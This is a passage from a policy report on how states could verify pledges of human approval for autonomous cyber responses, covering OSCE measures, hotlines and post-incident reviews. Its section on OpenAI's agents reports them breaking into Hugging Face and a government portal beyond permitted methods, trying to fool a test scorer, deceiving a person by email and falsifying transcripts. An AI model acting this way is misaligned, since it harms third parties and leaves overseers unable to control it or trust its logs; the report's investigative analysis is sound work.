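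The directors must report on the programme within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, to the president's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director. The memorandum requires no report to Congress or the public, and the 48-hour duty covers only military operations. According to CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, the text lacks details that will decide whether the effort succeeds.

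If A adopted each set of rules in turn, the wipe in C would look like this.

| Rules | Who would approve the wipe | What C would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The police chain of command and, if there was time, the commission, though the official examples are milder than a wipe | The hosting firm would receive a notice, and the wipe would add one to a published total |
| Britain, section 7 | A minister, perhaps months earlier and for a whole class of acts | Nothing about the wipe |
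| Netherlands, armed forces | The government and its military commanders | Nothing about the wipe |
| United States, armed forces | Officials or commanders named in secret rules | Nothing, although congressional committees would be notified |
| United States, court warrant | Nobody, because the servers are outside the judge's jurisdiction | Nothing |
| United States, private companies | Two directors, in writing, if the attackers appeared to be a criminal group | Nothing about the wipe |

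### Does autonomy weaken legislatures?

Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools will make it harder for parliaments to check their governments. Legislators may not know that a system exists, or may not understand it. Even Congress, with its large expert staffs, had trouble obtaining the 2018 memorandum on cyber operations, and Hungary's defence committee had a budget of about €4,000 in 2004. Parliaments also lose the chance to be consulted on particular operations, because the software acts too fast. Two states with automated responses could be in a serious confrontation before a 48-hour notice was due. Afterwards, committees would have to reconstruct an opaque system's decisions without battlefield reporting from journalists.

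She expects power to shift inside governments too, from diplomats and lawyers to the military operators and programmers who understand the tools. That would hurt C, because a foreign ministry is the department most likely to ask who else uses the servers.

Her most troubling example, which does not involve autonomy, is the American government's disclosure in 2013 that the National Security Agency had misinformed the court supervising its collection of telephone records. The director of national intelligence blamed this partly on the complexity of the technology, and said that the agency's components had no shared understanding of how it worked. A judge can therefore pass on a false assurance in good faith, and B would have no way to notice.

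Deeks offers several replies herself. Someone has to write an autonomous system's rules before it is deployed, which gives lawyers, diplomats and legislators an opportunity they lack when a commander makes a sudden decision. A transparent algorithm may also be easier to audit than a human decision-maker. Legislatures could require human confirmation before a tool attacks a target it has found, or allow only reversible effects. They could also appoint independent experts with security clearances to inspect the systems and publish unclassified findings.

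A 2018 act of Congress lets the president and the defence secretary authorise proportionate action in foreign cyberspace against systematic campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks notes that an autonomous system could rely on that authority only if it could tell that an attack came from one of those four countries. Software would struggle to do this, and A's system could not have done it on the night of the wipe. The rule may also give another state a reason to disguise its attack as Russian or Iranian, to provoke a response.

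Japan provides the best support for the replies. Its parliament debated the 2025 bills for more than 39 hours and set the commission's role and reporting duties before the police had used the new power. But legislators who shape software in advance are approving a class of responses. They can vouch for the rules the software is supposed to follow, though somebody still has to establish what it did in a particular case.

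### States without independent overseers

If B has no commission or court that could refuse its security services, A still cannot conclude that B's software acts without approval. An authoritarian leadership that distrusts its own officers may well insist on personally deciding more operations than a democratic one does. Without such an overseer, A lacks a source of evidence, so it should keep its earlier estimate.

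A legally required overseer may also add little assurance if it cannot see what the services do. Russian law required a court order before the security services could intercept telephone calls. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that the services had equipment giving them direct access to the networks, so they did not have to show the order to the telephone company. Russian rules also prohibited logging the interceptions. Supervisors could inspect authorised interceptions but had no way to discover unauthorised ones. This case suggests that a foreign government assessing any country's approval rules should ask whether the overseer can see what the machines did as well as what officials signed.

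Leaks and foreign prosecutions sometimes provide evidence that domestic oversight does not. In March 2025 the United States charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's security ministries. Prosecutors alleged that the company carried out some intrusions at the ministries' request and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the results. These accusations come from a rival government and concern spying rather than cyber responses, but they give foreigners more specific evidence about who decides on Chinese operations than Xi Jinping's promise of human control does.

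B's officials may also judge A's institutions by their experience with B's own. If B's courts approve whatever the security services ask for, those officials may assume that A's commission does too, however often it has refused. Published refusals might persuade some of them. Others would want to question A directly, which requires somebody in A who will answer.

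## What do OSCE-style measures and hotlines add?

If State C wants to ask A about the wipe, it may already know whom to call. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and every EU country, and all but one have named a point of contact, an office that the others can reach about a cyber incident. Naming one is a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other. These measures give outsiders no access to A's system or logs, so C has to judge A's answers by what it can find out for itself.

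### Where the measures came from

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments set up a direct link that carried text instead of speech, giving both sides a written record. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that Washington used the link during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

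One message from 1967 resembles the one A would have to send. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier sent aircraft to reach it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet warships were in the area, so Soviet commanders could compare the flight with Johnson's explanation.

In 1975 thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which they agreed to announce large military manoeuvres three weeks ahead. Later agreements in Europe added inspections. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, sorts such measures into four kinds: sharing information, giving notice, letting others observe, and limiting military activity. Governments have adopted cyber confidence-building measures without any verification mechanism. Pleil blames a lack of practical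 methods and of political will, and she adds that such measures can help prevent unintended conflicts but not deliberate ones.

### The OSCE's sixteen measures

OSCE states agreed on eleven cyber measures in December 2013 and five more on 10 March 2016. Every state made a political commitment to them, but they are not legally binding. Six of these sixteen measures matter most for a pledge of human approval.

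| Measure | What states agreed to do | What has happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, national views | Share their views on cyber threats, in as much detail as they choose | Only some states regularly use the secure network for this |
| 3, consultation | Hold talks to reduce the risk of misperception and of political or military tension | No state has used it in a real case, but states practised it in 2024 and 2025 |
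| 7, national organisation | Share information on their institutions, strategies and policies | States had posted more than 200 documents by 2019, and have used the platform somewhat less since |
| 8, contact points | Name a contact, update the details every year and report changes within 30 days | 56 of the 57 states have named one |
| 9, terminology | List their national terms and work towards a common glossary | Serbia runs a public website with more than 2,000 terms |
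| 13, protected channels | Help officials to use secure channels in a crisis | States have templates for exchanging information about an incident |

The other ten deal with matters such as laws against cybercrime, partnerships with companies and the reporting of software flaws.

Russia and the United States both supported the 2016 decision, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) includes a Russian statement that states can reach consensus on such questions "regardless of the political situation". Ukraine accused Russia of aggression at the same meeting. Nine days after the meeting, according to a 2018 US indictment, Russian military intelligence officers sent the phishing email that gave them access to the messages of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. None of the sixteen measures prohibits such an operation. Rivals could agree on the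 measures because they require so little, and the Russian delegation stressed that they were voluntary.

Measure 3 is the one C would want to use. It lets a state that suspects another of causing an incident ask for talks, share what it knows and request that the activity stop, without accusing anyone in public. Germany and Switzerland took on developing the procedure. Pleil rates the measure as widely implemented because states have tested the procedure in exercises, but they have never used it in a real incident. C would therefore be the first to use it with a state that has something to hide.

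### Participation and contact checks

In an anniversary booklet of October 2023, the OSCE reported that the share of states using its measures had risen from 61 per cent in 2015 to 98 per cent in 2022, or 56 of its 57 members. This gives too favourable a picture, because it counts any state that had put at least one of the sixteen measures into practice. A state could have been counted for naming a contact point and doing nothing else.

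The OSCE secretariat has tested the contact points since 2016 and now does so twice a year. In the simplest check, a contact point must confirm its details within 24 hours. In harder ones, officials from several states have 48 hours to deal with an invented cross-border incident. The secretariat gives states anonymised results, so they can see how well the network performs, but a government whose office never answers does not have to explain itself. Even a perfect score would be of little use to B on the night of the wipe, when it has to decide on its reply within hours.

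Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 damaged older European arrangements more than it damaged the cyber measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Helsinki rules on military manoeuvres. The cyber contact network kept meeting, and Pleil reports that all participating states engaged constructively in the 2024 exercise on consultation. In June 2026, 63 representatives from 41 states attended the OSCE's annual meeting of contact points, while the other 16 states sent nobody. The OSCE's own project description, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, says the network has "significant untapped potential".

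### The UN directory and the Global Mechanism

China, Japan and Australia do not belong to the OSCE, so they need a wider network. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that two groups of UN experts recommended in 2013 and 2015 that states exchange national contacts. The UN opened a directory of these contacts in May 2024. By then 92 states had named contacts, and the UN planned its first "ping" for 10 June (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024). A ping is a test message used to measure how long a contact takes to respond (UNIDIR, 2023). Digital Watch later put the number of participating states at 116, about 60 per cent of the UN's members.

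A ping shows that somebody reads the messages, but not whether that person could find out who approved a wipe. A delegate from Vanuatu made a similar point about all such channels, telling the United Nations that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". Vanuatu has a handful of officials to operate every channel it belongs to. If C is a small state, the person who receives A's message may also have to investigate the servers.

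The directory now has a permanent forum behind it. On 11 July 2025, after four years of negotiation, a UN working group agreed by consensus to create a Global Mechanism on cyber security. It is the UN's first permanent body on the subject, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. Its first organisational meetings took place in March 2026, and 61 states gave their views, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). States approved two working groups, one on threats, norms and law and the other on helping poorer countries build their defences.

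Some governments want the Mechanism to improve the directory. One delegation suggested this as a topic for the group on norms, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. A state could propose in that group that each directory entry also name the office that approves external responses. But the Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government that wants to keep its approval rules secret could block a common requirement. A and a few like-minded states would probably do better to add the information to their own entries and see whether others follow.

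### Attaching the pledge

A could include its approval rules in the OSCE's existing yearly exchange. Each state submits one consolidated document, the secretariat circulates it, and any other state may ask about it directly or at a meeting of the working group, which in practice meets four times a year. Other governments would then receive A's rules on a known date and could compare them with the previous year's. A could still replace the rules in secret, as Washington did in 2018, but it would then have to lie in its next submission or omit a section that other states expected.

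A statement of a few lines would be enough if it answered the questions on which governments' definitions differ.

| Question | A's answer | What another government could test |
|---|---|---|
| Which office approves external responses? | The operations office of the national cyber centre | Whether the office answers, and whether A's published law gives it the power |
| Which types may software carry out without asking again? | Redirecting traffic from a botnet, and nothing else | Whether A ever deletes data faster than a person could decide |
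| May software add targets after approval? | No | Whether responses hit machines that had no part in an attack |
| Does failure to cancel count as approval? | No | Nothing directly |
| How many officers can approve a response at night? | Two | Whether one of them can be reached at three in the morning |

The questions also avoid the need for a common definition. In 2013 the OSCE's states promised to work towards an agreed glossary "in the longer term". Ten years later the organisation reported that nobody intended to produce one, and Serbia's website lists each country's terms side by side. States that cannot agree on what "human approval" means can still say whether they count an officer's silence as approval. If two governments answer differently, they learn of a disagreement that a shared pledge with a vague word like "appropriate" would have hidden.

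Naming the approving office would fill a gap in the present network. The existing contacts are usually a technical response team and a foreign ministry, and neither would normally approve an external response. If C rang A's technicians about the wipe, they might truthfully say they knew nothing about it. A message can also reach a government without reaching the officials who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators.

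A would have reasons to hesitate, because an office listed in a directory becomes a target for foreign spies, and test calls would reveal roughly how many people A has on duty. A can limit the damage by listing the office and a telephone number but no individuals, and by routing calls through a separate duty desk authorized to wake the approving officer.

A tabletop exercise, in which officials work through an invented incident, could then test the arrangement. The organisers could use the wipe in State C and tell only one member of A's team whether an officer had approved it or the software had acted alone. C's team would ask through the normal channel who had approved the wipe. The organisers would measure how long A took to answer, whether the answer was right, and whether C's team believed it. Running the exercise several times, with approved and unapproved wipes in random order, would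 show how often a foreign government can tell them apart. If C's team did no better than guessing, A would know that its messages needed more detail.

An exercise can reveal that A has no way of finding out who approved a cyber response. A government that needs two days to find out who approved a simulated wipe will not do better with a real one. An exercise cannot show how A normally behaves, because the participating officials know that others are watching.

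### Hotlines between rivals

Unlike a contact directory, which serves many governments, a hotline connects two. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin extended their countries' nuclear hotlines to cyber incidents. Pleil lists three lines of communication. The two countries' computer emergency teams could exchange technical information, the centres that already sent notices about missile launches could send notices about cyber incidents, and a voice line connected the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

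Pleil writes that these arrangements lasted until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014. Yet according to War on the Rocks, Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Both accounts can be right if the cooperation ended but the equipment stayed connected. The warning came eight days before the vote, after WikiLeaks had been publishing the stolen campaign emails for weeks. Press reports described the Russian answer as noncommittal.

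This was an odd use of a line meant for clearing up misunderstandings, because the Americans were confident that they understood. The link made them certain that their written message had reached the top of the Russian government, so Moscow could not later say that nobody had complained. They learned nothing from the reply that they could check.

Obama's September 2015 agreement with Xi committed the United States and China to respond promptly to each other's requests for information and help about malicious cyber activity. It also provided for a hotline, opened in 2016, for requests that stalled. The hotline served police and security ministries pursuing criminals, so it would be poorly suited to a call about a military response.

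Hotlines also fail when one side refuses to talk, as has happened between the American and Chinese armed forces. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. China objected to the shootdown and had no wish to make the aftermath easier. If A relies on a hotline to explain a wipe, it should expect an angry government not to answer, and should also send a written message.

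The newest channel is still mainly an agreement. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. American and Chinese statements described the AI channel in similar terms, so it is better corroborated than the Shenzhen statement about human involvement in military decisions. War on the Rocks notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification mechanism.

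The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government had made clear by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. Trump and Xi went to Shenzhen intending to bring the channel closer to operation. Afterwards, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, published the next day, noted that the White House had not yet released its own account. The public record up to then describes only an agreement to build the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

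If the channel defines an incident as an AI system going wrong, a government that uses it to explain a wipe is implicitly claiming that no human approved the action. A wipe that an officer approved and an AI agent carried out would fall outside the channel, although it might alarm the other side just as much. A better definition would cover any action in which software chose or struck a foreign target, whether or not a human approved it.

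### The night of the wipe, hour by hour

Suppose A has adopted the draft pledge and keeps it, and A, B and C all belong to a network like the OSCE's. A duty officer approves the wipe at 02:05, and the disks go blank at 02:14.

In the intervening nine minutes, A could warn C. But C's contact point has never had to answer in less than a day, and the intruders could open the breakers at any moment. A reasonable officer would conclude that C was unlikely to read a warning in time.

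By 02:20 B's operators have noticed that both servers have vanished. B is the government most likely to retaliate and the one A is least likely to call, since nobody in A knows that B is involved. B could call A, but asking what happened to the servers would mean admitting to the intrusion. A hotline between them therefore goes unused during the hours when B most needs to know whether the servers vanished because of a decision or a malfunction.

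A can get round this at 02:45 by sending a short notice to every contact point in the network. In it, A states that it has disabled two servers that were attacking its electricity supply, that an official approved the action beforehand, that the action is over, and that it plans no other that night. A does not name C or the hosting firm. B can read the notice without admitting anything, and A does not need to know that B is the government it is reassuring. The drawback for A is that every other government, including future attackers, learns that A can reach rented servers abroad and does so at night.

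At the same time, A sends C a longer message with the addresses of the servers, the exact time, samples of the hostile commands and the name of the approving office. A also attaches the assessment that its officer read under clause 3 of the pledge. According to that assessment, three other companies kept files on the machines.

C's technician opens the message at 06:30 and calls the hosting firm. The firm can confirm that the disks are blank, check its network records for connections to A's substations, and compare the three companies with its customer list. Because blank disks don't show who used them, an accurate assessment suggests that A gathered the information before 02:14. C still cannot tell whether the officer read it or software compiled it and nobody looked.

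At 10:30 the railway booking system in B's capital stops working, and some of B's generals suspect a second strike by A. B can use the hotline now, because it admits nothing by asking about a railway. A replies that it had no part in the failure. B's engineers may need days to confirm this, but B's leaders can already judge the denial in light of the 02:45 notice, in which A disclosed one action unprompted and said that it planned no more. The notice is modest evidence that the denial is true, but it may persuade them to wait until the engineers have checked for a faulty update.

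Each of these statements could be a lie.

| What A says | Why it would help | Why A might lie | What others could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We disabled the two servers" | C stops looking for another culprit | It has little reason to, since it accepts liability | The hosting firm's records |
| "An official approved it beforehand" | B knows that the action was intended | To hide that software acted alone | Whether the named office answers, and how fast the response came |
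| "We plan nothing further tonight" | B need not prepare for another strike | To catch B off guard | What happens during the night |
| "Our software acted without approval" | B may decide not to retaliate | To excuse a deliberate attack | Whether A compensates the owners and changes its system |
| "We did not cause the railway failure" | B looks for a fault of its own | To hide a second strike | B's own investigation, over several days |

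A's claim that an official approved the response will carry different weight with different audiences. B is angry, and A could calm it by blaming the software. If A instead tells B that an official made the decision, A gives up its easiest excuse, so B has some reason to believe the claim. C and A's own parliament care whether A has kept its pledge. They should give the claim less weight, because a government that had broken the pledge would say the same thing.

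A false admission of malfunction is the most dangerous entry in the table, because a channel makes it easy. A government that has struck too hard can call within the hour, blame its software and ask for patience. Besides the compensation that clause 6 of the pledge requires, B can insist that A switch off the function that failed and explain later what went wrong. A state that really has lost control of its software will want to switch it off anyway.

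### What the sender does not know

An honest government can also pass on something false. In 1962 a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, Georgi Bolshakov, assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. He apparently believed it, since his superiors had not told him about the missiles.

Software can put a whole government in Bolshakov's position. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. No American official had ordered this. If Australian officials had noticed the intrusion first, traced it to the United States and asked Washington about it over a working hotline, an American duty officer would have checked with the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, found nothing, and truthfully answered that the government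 knew of no such operation. Washington could not have given a better answer until OpenAI had examined its own records and told somebody, and in the meantime Australia would have been looking for another culprit.

The Straits Times quotes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers an AI hotline a step in the right direction for cases like this. He adds that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The United States and Australia are allies with no reason to expect an attack from each other. A rival told "we know of no such operation" could not tell from the words whether the statement was true, a lie or an admission that nobody had checked.

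The same gap affects A's pledge, because A's contact point can speak only for responses the approval office knows about. A could make its replies more honest by saying whom it has asked. For example, it could reply, "The cyber centre and the armed forces have confirmed that they did not do this, and we are waiting for the intelligence service and four contractors." C would learn much more from this than from a flat denial, and could ask again later.

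### Does repeated use create evidence?

The argument against relying on OSCE-style measures and hotlines is that they only transmit states' own statements, and a state that would break its pledge would also lie about it. On this view, they are useful for reducing misreading but do not verify any of those statements.

Defenders of the measures reply that a long series of statements becomes evidence, even if no single one does. UN guidelines on confidence-building, which Pleil quotes, hold that a state can demonstrate the seriousness of its commitment "only by consistent implementation over time". The reply is right about some of A's promises, including its promise to give notice of external responses. Suppose, for illustration, that the owners of foreign machines, working alone, discover one in five of A's external responses and trace them to A. If A hid ten responses, the chance that none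 would be discovered would be 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Other governments could therefore be fairly sure of catching a state that habitually failed to give notice. If several years passed in which every discovered response had been announced, they would have good reason to trust A's notices.

But they would have tested only the promise to give notice. A hosting firm that discovers a wipe and finds that A announced it to the firm's government has confirmed that A told the truth about what it did, but not about who approved it. A hundred accurate notices would show that A is reliable on the points others can check, and C would have to assume that A is equally truthful about approval, which C cannot check. That assumption is riskier to make about governments than about most people, because a reputation for honesty is most valuable to a government when it decides to lie.

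Present arrangements also make it hard for a state to build a record. The OSCE's contact checks are anonymous, and Pleil observes that agreements between two countries are usually confidential, so a state that behaves well with one rival gets no credit from the others. States that want credit could let the OSCE publish their results by name. States with poor results would probably refuse, and their refusal would be mildly informative.

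A record also helps states notice unusual behavior. War on the Rocks notes about older measures that once states know what to expect from each other, departures from it can serve as a warning. If A has announced every known response within an hour for five years, and one night two servers go blank and no message comes, C has to consider that somebody else did it, that A does not know what its own software has done, or that A has changed its rules. C cannot tell these apart by sending another message. Its officials would need to meet A's and go through what happened that night.

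## Can a review after an incident establish who approved what?

Rival navies have met to review incidents for more than fifty years. A national board of experts has reviewed cyber incidents, and so have outsiders whom a company allowed to read its logs. The three kinds of review differ in who takes part, what the reviewers may see and what they publish, and these differences determine how much State C could learn about the wipe.

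### Rival navies at one table

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other closely, made threatening manoeuvres and sometimes collided. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. It requires captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance.

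Two of its procedures matter more for a cyber pledge than these rules. Each navy reports incidents to the other through naval attachés rather than diplomats, and delegations meet every year to review the past year's encounters. According to Khabarhub's review of a history of the agreement by a scholar named Winkler, he considers both procedures essential to its durability.

Two years after the agreement entered into force, incidents had fallen from a hundred a year to forty, according to Pedrozo (2012). The agreement may not explain the whole drop, since relations were improving anyway and the American war in Vietnam was ending. Its survival in bad years is better evidence of its value. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County. The Naval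 Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that May's annual review in Moscow, but the Americans kept the meeting so they could press their complaint there.

The meetings continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, though the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes breaks of several years. Delegations met in Moscow in July 2018, for what the U.S. Navy described as a professional discussion of the past year's intercepts and encounters, and again in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) considers it unclear whether such arrangements could handle today's naval tensions.

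The naval meetings seldom had to establish who approved a manoeuvre, because every ship has a captain. On 12 February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. A Soviet ship had warned by radio that it had orders to prevent violations of territorial waters and might strike, so the Americans knew that the collision was policy and not bad steering. The agreement still could not settle the dispute, because it covered the high seas and the two governments disagreed about passage through territorial waters, which required a separate text in 1989. In the wipe there is no captain to identify, so a joint review would first have to establish who approved it.

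European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed agreements of this type with the Soviet Union. The United States and China made a weaker arrangement in 1998. They hold similar yearly consultations and keep the details private, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea, Information Warfare, and Other Hindrances*. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* criticizes the arrangement for neither preventing nor resolving the 2001 collision between an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter.

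In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo opposes copying the 1972 US-Soviet agreement in full for China, partly because he considers the US and Chinese governments' readings of the law of the sea irreconcilable. A joint review of cyber responses would meet the same difficulty if one state counted pre-authorisation as approval and the other did not.

In 2021 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the 1972 model, mainly for autonomous aircraft and vessels. The yearly meeting would transfer to cyber operations better than the rules of conduct. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it and can film it, but B would have to admit to the intrusion before it could ask about its two lost servers. B might avoid this by giving A a list of, say, forty servers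 that went offline during the year, only two of them its own, and asking which ones A had disabled. A would still learn forty addresses that interest B, so B would need to take care in choosing the thirty-eight that are not its own.

### A national board of experts

The US Cyber Safety Review Board brought senior federal officials together with experts from private companies. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. It published three reports, which covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool (2022), a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$ (2023), and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service (2024).

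The Microsoft report shows that persistent experts can get an unsupported explanation corrected. Hackers had used a stolen signing key, which let them forge logins, to read mail at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how they probably got the key. The board found that the company had no evidence for it, and Microsoft corrected it in March 2024 after the board had asked about it repeatedly. State A's first account of who approved a wipe could also be a plausible guess, and a technically competent reviewer who keeps asking for the underlying record has a fair chance of finding out whether it is.

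The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2023 the department asked Congress for a limited power to subpoena records, but Congress did not grant it. For the Log4j report, the board questioned the Chinese government, which answered some questions but did not say whether it had punished the Chinese company that reported the flaw. Companies mostly cooperated, perhaps because refusing would have looked bad. An intelligence agency would risk much less by refusing, since the public would probably never hear of it.

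Biden's order directed the board to start with the Russian intrusion into federal agencies through the software company SolarWinds, but the board never carried out that review. In January 2025, under President Trump, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, so the board never finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Foreign governments will give little weight to a board whose members an administration can remove in a day.

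The board's remit included how federal agencies responded to attacks, but it examined only what others had done to American networks, never an American operation abroad. A country could have such a board review its own operations abroad. The members would need security clearances, fixed terms and a legal power to demand records, and A would have to accept in advance that they might publish an embarrassing finding.

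### Outside investigators at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to an unusually detailed inquiry into an operation that software had carried out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

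On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert on OpenAI's own systems led it to look further, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its investigators had seen an OpenAI machine's name in their evidence. Both companies wanted to know what had happened, so they were able to establish the connection by comparing records. If C's hosting firm and A's cyber centre compared records as willingly, they could probably establish within days that A wiped the servers.

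OpenAI then admitted three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, spoke to nine staff in some depth, and read transcripts from about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

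The researchers worked from seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates in scope. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans for improvement, and anything the agents did to OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the researchers could say whether they thought a removal mattered.

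The choice of which transcripts to show the investigators mattered as much as the removal of text. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected by its staff. The researchers drew a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcripts they came from. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that the selected set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and supplied a much larger set produced by a simple, openly described search. Using the same sampling method, the researchers estimated that the larger set covered slightly over 90 per cent. Without these tests, they would not have known how much was missing.

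Both reports indicate that humans did not direct the attack. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. METR found that the agents' instructions confined them to one permitted method, that many of them recognised the attack as out of bounds, and that none tried to alert a person. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That judgement relied heavily on an AI system's labelling of the motives of 100 agents, which the researchers had no time to check carefully.

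Nobody ordered the attack, but people had made decisions that let it happen. According to OpenAI's report, on-call staff advised after an alert on 27 June that the test run need not stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the main break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed or neglected signs. Reviewers who asked only who approved the attack would have correctly learned that nobody did, but they would have missed the decisions that let it happen, which are the most useful thing to learn. If A's software wipes a server by itself, C should also ask who last had a reason to switch the software off and let it run.

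The transcripts also contain approvals, but they came from agents. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing a real person under false pretences, and complied when another refused. An AI system the researchers used for analysis later treated one deceptive act as less worrying because the other agents had approved it. A log containing the word "approved" is therefore weak evidence of human approval until somebody establishes that the approver was a person.

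Some of the logs were also false. Agents had made transcripts show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The cases it found were small tests, and METR could not exclude better-hidden ones. Investigators of a state's software would face the same problem unless the system kept its logs where the agents could not reach them.

The researchers had to reconstruct even the order of events, because the transcripts did not record when each action happened. They estimated times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. If an officer in A signed at 02:20 for a wipe at 02:14, the method would usually place the signature after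 the wipe, but it would be least reliable where clock readings were scarce.

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The researchers could review more than a thousand long transcripts that quickly only because AI systems read most of the material. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described those systems as "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

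The article also criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms. METR acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this influenced their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating the text but not their conclusions. In a separate exercise that overlapped with the investigation, researchers from the same two nonprofits reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, with deeper access but less freedom to publish. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A state would probably push for the same exchange, offering a reviewer more files in return for a shorter public report.

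### An international attribution body

If neither the responding state nor its rivals will hold a proper inquiry, an international body might. Microsoft suggested in 2016 that governments and companies create one, comparing it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics with no government representatives. Its findings would be easier to believe because it would be independent of governments.

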